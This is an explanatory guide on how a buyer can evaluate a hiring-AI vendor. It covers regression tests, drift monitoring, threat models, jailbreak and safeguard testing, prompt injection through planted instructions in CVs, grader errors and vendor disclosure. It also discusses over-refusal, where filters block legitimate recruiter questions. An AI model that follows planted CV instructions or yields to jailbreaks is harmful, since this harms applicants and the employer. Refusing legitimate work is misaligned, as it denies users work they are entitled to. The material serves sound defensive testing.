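*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites real cases of models' output changing. In one study, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Extra text around the code can stop it from running, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had become worse at programming, but a product that ran the code automatically would have broken either way. In 2025 Anthropic reported three bugs that had degraded Claude's answers, one of which misrouted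 up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

Chishti and colleagues also saw Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest a silent change caused this, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, and a vendor that tests only once can't tell which it was.

Requesting a fixed version removes much, but not all, of this risk. The developer may still change the servers or filters around the model, and it will eventually retire the version. For example, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026 and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Kelly and colleagues. A vendor that stays on an old version may also miss improvements and security fixes. Pellworth should use fixed versions where it can, record which one it uses, and plan the move to the next before the developer retires the current one.

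### Regression tests

A regression test runs the same cases on the old and new versions to find out what has become worse. Comparing only the averages defeats the purpose. In this invented example, accuracy on 1,000 applications rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new version gets 40 applications wrong that the old one got right. If 25 of those 40 applicants had career breaks, Pellworth has a serious problem despite the better average. The improvement could also be due to chance, since McNemar's test gives a statistic of 3.61, just below the usual cut-off of 3.84.

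*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two versions produce a different outcome. Here it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The figure identifies cases to inspect, but some changes are improvements. It also misses changes in wording that leave the outcome the same, such as when the assistant still answers a question but now answers it wrongly.

Because outputs vary, each case needs several runs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses five and sorts tasks by how the number of successes changed. A task is newly solved if successes rise from zero, and lost if they fall to zero. Smaller changes count as improved or degraded reliability. A drop from five successes to four may be due to chance, but a drop from five to none deserves an explanation.

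Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate pass mark for each kind of risk and holding an update for review if it misses any of them. Pellworth might require at least 90% accuracy for every job, an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and no serious failures by the interview agent. It should also add new cases to each test, as *RADE* advises, because engineers gradually tune a product to any fixed set of cases.

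### Change notices and monitoring after deployment

The model developer's release notes won't be enough for the chain. Chishti and colleagues observe that such notes describe general improvements but rarely disclose what has become worse. No developer can know how an update affects Pellworth's threshold, either. Pellworth should send its own notice before a planned change, with the date, the parts affected, the regression results by job and how long the old version will stay available. For an unplanned change, the contract could require notice within two working days of discovery.

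Pellworth can discover unplanned changes only if it looks for them. Ordinary monitoring software detects error messages and slow responses, but a change in the system's judgment causes neither. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that is supposed to list non-stop flights first and, after a quiet update, sometimes doesn't. Nothing crashes, and the company notices weeks later, when customer satisfaction has fallen.

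*GardenBench* (2026) runs the same prompts every day to detect this kind of drift. Pellworth could rescore 200 fixed applications every night. If about two decisions normally change, it could set an alarm to go off when eight or more do, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 nights.

A fixed test set reveals changes in the system but not in the applicants. If a nearby factory closes and several hundred machine operators apply for warehouse jobs, the nightly test results will look normal even if the tool misjudges all of them. Pellworth and the chain therefore also need to track live results, including selection rates by job and group, and how often recruiters overrule the tool.

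### Documents a vendor should hold

| Document | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Repeated-run report | Number of runs, and the cases that always, sometimes and never succeeded, by job |
| Rewording and unfamiliar-input report | Decisions that changed after rewording and on plain reruns; results for jobs and formats kept out of development |
| Confidence report | Stated confidence against actual results, by job; guesses on unanswerable questions and refusals on answerable ones |
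| Severity report | Definitions of each level, counts, an account of every serious failure and the limits on what the system can do |
| Version register | The exact model version, instructions, filters and threshold in use on each date, and when the developer plans to retire the model |
| Regression reports | Cases gained and lost in each update, pass marks, and who approved any exception |
| Change notices and monitoring log | What Pellworth told customers and when; nightly results, alarms and responses |

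The chain can start by comparing the date of the last change in the version register with the date of the last regression report. If the change is more recent, Pellworth has not tested the version it is selling.

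## Testing resistance to misuse

So far, every test has covered only the intended use of Pellworth's product. But a recruiter might ask it to work out an applicant's religion, or an applicant might hide an instruction to it in a CV. The product could be accurate, consistent and easy to explain and still follow both instructions.

### Who might misuse the system, and with what access

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they want and what access they have. Pellworth's could begin like this:

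| Who | What they want | Access |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | An applicant's health or religion | A named account, the CVs and unlimited questions |
| An applicant | A place on the shortlist | The text of one CV per application |
| A thief with a recruiter's password | Thousands of people's personal details | Everything the recruiter can see |

The recruiter, the applicant and the thief each call for a different test. Training the assistant to refuse questions about religion may stop the recruiter, but it won't stop the applicant, who never talks to the assistant. Limiting how many CVs one account can open in an hour would probably do more to stop the thief than any refusal.

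The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models and their safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to begin by turning each rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards, and to name the people those safeguards should stop. For example, Pellworth's usage policy forbids recruiters from inferring an applicant's health. A matching requirement that Pellworth could test, and could fail, might be that a recruiter with an ordinary account can't get the assistant to make such an inference, even after trying all day.

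The institute then asks for a list of system, access and maintenance safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, prevent some people from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as regular retests, keep the other safeguards working.

Access matters most with models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, reporting on an analysis by the institute, notes that their safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. This is a serious problem for anyone worried that criminals will run the model themselves. It matters less to the supermarket chain, because recruiters and applicants would still use such a model only through Pellworth's product.

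### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures whether a system could help someone do harm if nothing stopped it, so evaluators usually switch the safeguards off. They have to leave them on for a safeguard test, which measures whether the safeguards stop people from getting that help.

*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for two GPT-5.6 models on requests for advanced cybersecurity work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted security professionals, responded to 95% of the requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. Sol responded to 2% without its system-level guardrails, which suggests that most of its refusals came from the model's training and not from filters around it.

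Sol looks less safe in a set of cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI reported later. It refused only 59% of those requests. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) Tester effort probably wasn't the only difference between these tests and the earlier ones, but a refusal rate means little unless the vendor also reports how hard the testers tried.

A capability test alone can overstate a product's danger, because the public may never get the version the evaluators used. It can also understate the danger if the evaluators limit the model's computing budget. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving at the largest budget the institute allowed, so its score was not an upper limit on its ability.

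A safeguard test alone doesn't measure how capable the model is of causing harm when a safeguard fails. Suppose an assistant refuses 99% of requests to write malicious software. The refusals protect nobody if the underlying model can't write working software, but the remaining 1% could do a great deal of damage if it writes excellent software.

Some kinds of misuse can do harm even when the AI is bad at the task. A recruiter who rejects someone because Pellworth's assistant guessed their religion from a CV has discriminated even if the guess was wrong, so Pellworth couldn't dismiss this risk by arguing that its assistant guesses badly.

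### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published a capability test of three OpenAI models, described in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network. Earlier networks of this kind contained a deliberate weak route for models to find, but this one had none. It took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. These are the results:

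| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and says the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

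Even so, the test is strong evidence that the two Astra models can cheaply find and carry out an attack on a fairly well-protected network without human help. It is also relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which concerns capability. According to OpenAI, a model can reach that threshold by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results support that rating for both Astra models.

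The test can't show whether a member of the public could get the same help, or whether the models would get past defenders who respond. Twelve successes out of 12 are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. "Hardened" can mean different things, too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of one of the same models, found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The targets probably differed, so a reader needs a description of the network as well as the score.

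If Pellworth builds its interview agent on GPT-6.2 Astra, the chain has good reason to limit which systems the agent can reach, in case an outsider takes control of it. But the chain shouldn't conclude from the choice of model that the agent will attack the chain's network.

### Controlled trials of what people achieve with AI help

A model may do well on a computer-based test of dangerous knowledge and still be little help to a person. Researchers can check this with what the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) called a human uplift evaluation. It compares what people achieve with AI to what they achieve with existing tools such as internet search.

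*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. The people assessing their samples didn't know who had used AI.

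The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 people did so with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

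Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), and higher completion rates in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks combined, added afterwards, estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

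Because the researchers assigned people at random, the trial is much better evidence of the effects of AI help than a survey of users would be. Its results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models give beginners a very large benefit on average. The trial can't show what experts could do. It also can't show whether beginners could complete a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Nor did it test safeguards, since the models' safety classifiers were off.

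The 2025 trial is also a poor guide to newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that, in its judgment, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is a developer's assessment, not a randomised trial, but a vendor that cites the 2025 trial to show that today's models are harmless is claiming far more than the trial supports.

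### Standard sets of harmful requests

The cheapest way to test safeguards is to give a system a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. Because everyone can use the same set, testers can compare results between systems and between versions.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, runs the well-known AILuminate benchmark. It launched in 2024 with requests in 12 hazard categories, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). A group of AI models grades the answers. MLCommons has since added a jailbreak benchmark, which compares a system's safety score in normal conditions with its score under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the difference the "Resilience Gap".

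In the first results, 35 of the 39 systems did worse under attack than in normal conditions, and the other four did the same. None earned a security grade above "Good", according to the MLCommons results page. These results are useful for understanding the industry, but the chain can't look up the model that Pellworth licenses because MLCommons withheld the systems' names.

The jailbreak benchmark was still a draft in June 2026, and MLCommons warns that the benchmark's graders make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It tests only single requests in English, so it doesn't cover a recruiter who can ask follow-up questions for an hour.

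A general benchmark is also unlikely to contain many questions about job applicants. Pellworth needs its own set of questions, written with recruiters and an employment lawyer, that covers health, religion, pregnancy and other protected matters. The set should include both direct and indirect questions, and Pellworth should withhold some of them from the engineers who adjust the safeguards.

### Red-teaming by experts and by software

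Expert red-teamers look for failures that a fixed set of tests would miss. They can follow up a partly successful attempt, combine weaknesses and use their knowledge of the setting. For example, a former recruiter may know how colleagues ask about illness without using the word.

Experts can find specific failures, but their results don't give a failure rate because they choose attempts they expect to work. If 30 of their 200 attempts succeed, this doesn't mean that 15% of recruiters' questions would cause a failure. A report that they found nothing means little unless it also gives the number of testers, their skills, the hours they spent and the access they had. Two people testing for an afternoon might miss a failure that 20 people would find in a month.

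Automated red-teaming uses software, often another AI model, to generate and try thousands of requests. It gives numerical results, and Pellworth can repeat it after every update. It may be less effective at finding kinds of attack that nobody has built into it. OpenAI says it uses automated red-teaming to look for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, and also runs regression tests with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

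Another approach is to measure how much it costs to break a system. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Cost is a sensible measure because MLCommons and many others accept that developers can't prevent jailbreaks completely. A buyer should distrust any vendor that claims its product is impossible to jailbreak.

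### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose testers make 500 attempts to get an applicant's health or religion from Pellworth's assistant, and 2 succeed. The attack success rate is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%, which sounds excellent. But a determined recruiter won't stop after one attempt. If each attempt independently has a 0.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰ = 33%

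| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 500 | 87% |

Two successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval for 2 out of 500 runs from about 0.1% to 1.4%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anywhere from about 10% to 77%. Even if none of the 500 attempts had succeeded, the rule of three shows that the result would be compatible with a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, a recruiter who made 100 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

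Real attempts are rarely independent. For example, two particular questions might always work while the other 498 never do. In that case, the recruiter will keep failing if he or she repeats a question that failed, but anyone who learns one of the two that work can succeed every time and share it with others. Pellworth can check for this by repeating each successful attempt, say 50 times.

People trying to misuse a system learn from failed attempts, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But a system that locks an account after several blocked questions limits how many attempts they get. A safeguard test should therefore include sessions in which the tester keeps trying until the system stops them, and count how many sessions succeed.

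### Hidden instructions in a CV

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a CV, a web page or an email. Roy and colleagues showed in experiments that unprotected hiring systems usually follow such instructions, so the attack is a practical concern for Pellworth.

To test for it, Pellworth could take 300 applications that scored below the threshold and run each one twice, once unchanged and once with a planted instruction to shortlist the applicant. Its invented results are:

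| Version of the CV | Put forward (of 300) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 |
| With a planted instruction | 24 |

Three applicants passed on the rerun because scores vary slightly, so the instruction accounts for about 21 of the 24, or 7% of applications. If Pellworth tests only the instructions its engineers had in mind when they built the filter, the result will look better than it should. An outside tester should write at least some of the instructions.

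Pellworth also has to run the filter on honest CVs. An applicant who wrote instructions for AI systems in a previous job may quote one, and the filter could mistake it for an attack. If the software automatically rejects suspicious CVs, an honest applicant could lose the chance of a job because of a false alarm. It would be better for the software to ignore the flagged text, score the rest and have a recruiter check the CV.

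Misuse can do more harm when the system can act. For the interview agent, testers should count the emails it sends and the calendars it opens because of a planted instruction, even if its written replies look normal. Model developers have begun to report prompt injection in agents separately. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on it, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

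### Checking the graders

When a test involves thousands of attempts, another AI model usually judges whether each one succeeded. If real successes are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false successes than real ones. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful and misses 10% of harmful ones. If 2 of 500 attempts really succeeded, it will report about seven successes on average, roughly five of them false.

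Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. The assistant might decline to discuss an applicant's health but then add that the gap in her work history "may reflect a long illness". A grader that checks only for a refusal would count that answer as safe. Before testing, Pellworth should define success by what the recruiter learns rather than by whether the assistant apologised.

People should read every answer that the grader marks as harmful and a sample of the rest, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The vendor can then report, along with the result, how often the grader marks harmless answers as harmful and how often it misses harmful ones.

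### Legitimate requests that the system refuses

An assistant that refuses everything would pass any test of harmful requests. The wrongful refusal rate measures the cost of such caution:

wrongful refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests

The chain has in-store pharmacies, so its recruiters have good reason to ask whether an applicant has worked in a diabetes clinic. A crude filter might refuse because the question mentions an illness. Pellworth's results for three settings of a filter might be:

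| Setting | Rule-breaking requests answered (of 200) | Legitimate requests refused (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 (20%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Medium | 12 (6%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Strict | 2 (1%) | 90 (9%) |

A vendor could truthfully quote 1% from the strict setting and 0.3% from the loose one, but the chain needs both rates at the setting it will use. The legitimate questions should also include many difficult ones, since any filter will let through an easy one like "When did she last work in a shop?"

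Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so any consistent difference between their scores on harmless work should be an unusually clean measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the version for all users, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos as the version for approved organisations. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards affecting tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

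Other published figures are easier to misread. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger, so it isn't a wrongful refusal rate. It is also an average over all users, and a biology company might see far more interruptions than a supermarket.

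### How two developers report safeguard results

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra both present safeguard results, but a buyer would struggle to compare them.

Anthropic's summary states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. To interpret this, a reader needs Anthropic's definition of critical severity and an account of how hard people searched. The summary is fairly open about the safeguards' drawbacks. They wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. They will continue to block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin.

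OpenAI mainly compares GPT-6 Astra with an older model. It says Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", citing offline tests and jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59% in the same tests.

That is a large improvement, and a figure is more informative than a general description. Astra still did not refuse 8.5% of the requests. The figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI's monitoring and account restrictions may stop some of the remaining requests, but people who keep trying may succeed more often.

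Readers can't tell from these statements which product is harder to misuse. One developer could have no critical failures but many moderate ones, while the other could have a high refusal rate but a single disastrous gap. The developers also use different attack sets, definitions and graders. Each company's figures are more useful for tracking its own progress than for comparing the two products.

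Pellworth should test every model that might answer a recruiter, including any fallback model. When Fable's safeguards block a request, a less capable Claude model may answer instead. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 was on that fallback model. Testing the main model alone would have missed all of them.

Both developers have since released newer versions, and the results above don't automatically apply to them.

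### What to publish and what to share in confidence

Vendors have a better reason for secrecy about misuse than about most other tests, because a full report could serve as instructions. MLCommons keeps its attack texts private for this reason. But results and methods of attack are easy to separate. Pellworth could publish a statement like this without helping anyone:

"In November we tested version 4.3 with all safeguards on. Six testers tried 500 times to learn an applicant's health or religion from the assistant, and succeeded twice. The assistant also refused 15 of 1,000 legitimate questions. People checked every success and a sample of the other answers. We will retest in February."

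Under a confidentiality agreement, the chain should also get the threat model, the list of safeguards, results by topic, the general kind of request that succeeded, how serious the answers were, and the results after the fix. The exact wording of a working attack should go only to the people who have to fix or verify it, which may include the developer of the licensed model. The AI Security Institute similarly recommends that developers let relevant third parties review their full argument that the safeguards are good enough, and sees value in publishing a possibly redacted version.

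A vendor should disclose a fault sooner if it hasn't fixed it. Pellworth can tell its customers that recruiters may be able to get health information from summaries of career gaps, and explain how to switch those summaries off, without revealing how to get the information.

Even if the vendor keeps some details confidential, the chain needs to know which version was tested, whether the safeguards were on, who tried to break them and for how long, how many attempts succeeded, how many legitimate requests failed, and when the vendor last retested. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a good result from a year ago may no longer hold even if Pellworth has changed nothing.

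The chain can also run a small test itself. With Pellworth's permission, ten of the chain's recruiters could spend an afternoon asking the assistant 300 questions about invented applicants, with half the questions legitimate and half against the rules. If the assistant reveals or guesses at someone's health even once, the chain can show Pellworth that answer and ask why its own testers didn't find the problem.

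## What vendors disclose when buyers ask

The supermarket chain will probably send Pellworth a questionnaire before running any tests of its own. Some of the best evidence on what vendors write in reply comes from American local governments, which buy AI for tasks such as reviewing building permits and answering residents' questions.

### What 39 completed forms contained

The GovAI Coalition began in 2023 as a group of US state and local governments and now has more than 600 public-sector members. It publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics including a product's purpose, training data and performance. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of the answers.

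Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials. Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale devised by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group. For performance testing, the scale works like this:

| Score | What the vendor provides | Example from a FactSheet |
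|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about testing, or reassurance without specifics | "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| 2 | Some information, such as a result without the method | Precision: "Current: 79.5% Target: 90%" |
| 3 | The method, the results, who ran the tests, and when and how the vendor retests | None of the 39 |

Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those named a metric, such as accuracy. Others reported results but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". One vendor wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and the wording in Pellworth's brochure is almost identical.

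None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. This seems the least serious gap, because a city would learn more from a test on its own permit applications than from a public benchmark, provided the vendor described the test properly.

Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70% to 90%. That is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. Twenty-two of the 39 vendors got the lowest score on training data. When invited to describe their approach to responsible AI, many vendors left the answer blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

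The scores measure what vendors wrote, so a vendor with excellent test records that filled in the form carelessly would score 1. But vendors in general may well disclose less than these 39, which had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure.

### Why the answers were so thin

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues they worried that competitors would see what they disclosed, because anything they send a government agency may become public under freedom of information laws. One said the information "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would leave out the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers were especially cautious.

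Competition may explain why vendors leave out their methods, but fear of liability better explains missing test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) points out that a developer who reports a model's risks may make lawsuits from injured customers more likely. If Pellworth writes down that women's selection rate for warehouse jobs is 75% of men's, a rejected applicant's lawyer may one day read it. Buyers who want honest answers should expect vendors to consider this risk.

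Vendors can't describe the inner workings of models they license. Several interviewees therefore wanted the form to offer standard answers for the most common models, because "everyone is using GPT".

Buyers are partly responsible too. One city finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how a product would solve the city's problem. Vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate, so a careful answer may give a vendor no advantage over a slogan. Because the registry also works as a marketplace, some vendors treat the form as advertising, including one that wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product.

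Some vendors may have had nothing to report. If a vendor names a metric but gives no number, it may never have run the test, it may have got a bad result, or its lawyer may have deleted the figure, so the buyer has to ask why the number is missing.

### Forms as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a voluntary public form can't support a rigorous evaluation and works better as the start of a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the system. One official recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship". The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. They also suggest that governments tell each other how past purchases went,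 and that buyers combine the forms with audits, pilots and tests.

They are convincing about the limits of forms, but their evidence that conversation produces better information is weaker, because it comes from a few interviews with people already involved in the coalition. A conversation also gives the chain no record to compare with next year's answers unless Pellworth puts its replies in writing.

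Wan and colleagues' index, which scores developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, provides some support from a different setting. Developers get one point for each kind of information they disclose. In 2025 the researchers sent 13 companies their draft scores, with reasons, and invited a response. The companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 answers each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Part of the increase may reflect information that the researchers had overlooked, but specific follow-up improved the answers. The chain could do the same by returning Pellworth's form with notes such as "Which version?" and "How many applications?"

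### What large model developers publish

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December, was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The decline is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and several others became stricter. Still, some disclosure clearly declined. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

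These are the results for testing:

| Information disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How well the safeguards added after training worked | 3 |
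| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Large developers publish far more test results than the vendors in the FactSheet study, but they favour the same kind of information. They tend to publish capability results, which help to sell a model, over risk results, which mostly help people assess whether it is a concern. The figures cover models from mid-2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they don't show what the companies disclose about their current products.

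The index also measures disclosure rather than quality. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, but this doesn't mean IBM's model is the least biased or the hardest to misuse.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and therefore demand more information. If so, the chain has some bargaining power. But one company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. Amazon, which the researchers also class as selling to businesses, scored only 39.

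Even when developers publish documentation, it is hard to compare. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. A buyer who wants comparable answers therefore has to specify what each answer should contain.

### How the wording of a question affects the answer

If the chain asks, "Do you test your tool for bias?", Pellworth can truthfully reply by stating its policy without giving any test results: "Yes, we are committed to fair hiring and test our software regularly."

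If the chain instead asks for the latest dated bias results, Pellworth has to send the May figures or admit that it has none. The May figures show the gap in warehouse jobs and are for version 4.2. Pellworth now sells version 4.3, so the chain also learns that Pellworth has no bias results for the current product.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) uses both kinds of question. Its security section asks whether the system has undergone red-teaming or similar tests, with boxes for yes, no and not applicable. A vendor that spent one afternoon on red-teaming two years ago could tick "yes", although an earlier question requests copies of any red-teaming analysis, so a careful reader could still notice how limited the testing was. The section on bias is much more demanding. Vendors must supply copies of evaluations and state who carried them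 out, when, with which metrics and datasets, and what changed as a result. They must also say whether the ACLU can request further tests.

Virginia state agencies fill in the Commonwealth's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* themselves, using information from the vendor. For security tests, the form has separate columns for whether the vendor conducted the test, whether it provided the results and whether the agency reviewed them. This keeps a vendor's claim from being treated as evidence. Agencies also record performance by subgroup, and note whether anyone has validated the vendor's figures or the agency is "relying on vendor claims".

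Virginia's questions on explainability are weaker. The agency ticks which explanation methods the vendor provides and who can understand them, but the form has no entry for whether the explanations are accurate. An agency that marks the system as an unexplainable "black box" is not allowed to use it for decisions, so it has a strong incentive to choose a different answer.

The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* mostly uses open questions, such as "How has the system been tested for this type of use?" These are harder to dodge than yes-or-no questions. They also suit a first meeting, because a small business can ask them without any technical knowledge. But Pellworth could answer a "how" question by describing its bias testing process accurately and at length, without mentioning a result. The guide partly addresses this by listing what to get in writing, including expectations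 for testing before and after deployment.

The GovAI form includes a question about the vendor's current level of performance, but more than half of vendors gave no result. The chain should therefore specify exactly what to attach, allow "not tested" as an answer, and say in advance that it will treat a blank as "not tested".

Here is how it could rewrite a question from these forms for each of the four properties:

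| Property | Original question | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | "How do you assess and reduce bias in the system?" (*Questions to ask AI suppliers*) | Attach your latest bias results for the version we would use, with the test date and the number of people scored and put forward in each group, for each job. |
| Explainability | "Is this AI system explainable?" (Commonwealth of Virginia) | Attach your latest test of whether changing the factors named in an explanation changes the score. Give the date, the number of explanations tested and the number that failed. |
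| Predictability | "How are updates managed and communicated?" (*Questions to ask AI suppliers*) | Attach the before-and-after results for your last update, with its date, the cases that got better or worse, and how many decisions changed when you reran the same inputs. |
| Misuse | "Has the AI system undergone red teaming, penetration testing, or adversarial testing" (ACLU) | Attach your latest test with all safeguards on. Give the date, version, testers, hours spent, attempts, successes and legitimate requests refused. |

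The chain should ask the vendor for its latest results rather than an example, because the vendor will pick a favorable example.

### What to do with a partial answer

Suppose Pellworth sends its May bias results, a good report on repeated runs and a short statement about misuse, but writes "proprietary" for explainability. This is a better reply than most of the 39 vendors gave, and the chain can deal with each gap separately.

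For the explanation tests, the chain can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or to read the file during a video call without keeping a copy. (A public agency may find this harder because of freedom of information laws.)

Pellworth can easily produce the missing bias results for version 4.3 by running the 942 warehouse applications from May through it and counting how many women and men it puts forward. If Pellworth won't, the chain can run the same test on its own past applications, as long as it has the right to use them this way and Pellworth's terms allow customers to test the product.

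A pilot shows how the tool performs on current applicants. The safest design is to let the tool score applications while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. No applicant is rejected because of the tool, and the chain can later compare the tool's scores with the recruiters' decisions. The recruiters may be biased too, so a disagreement doesn't prove the tool was wrong.

Pilots are often too small to detect a difference between groups. If the tool really puts forward 40% of men and 30% of women, a pilot with 50 of each has less than a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant gap. For an 80% chance, the chain would need about 360 women and 360 men applying for the same kind of job. It could reach that number by running the pilot at more stores or for longer.

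The contract can cover what the chain can't establish before it buys. Virginia's list of contract terms includes the right to audit the system, have it independently tested and return to an earlier version, along with procedures for testing updates and a warranty about bias with steps for fixing problems. The warranty helps settle who pays if the tool discriminates, but on its own it is only a promise, like a policy, and nobody will discover the discrimination without a test.

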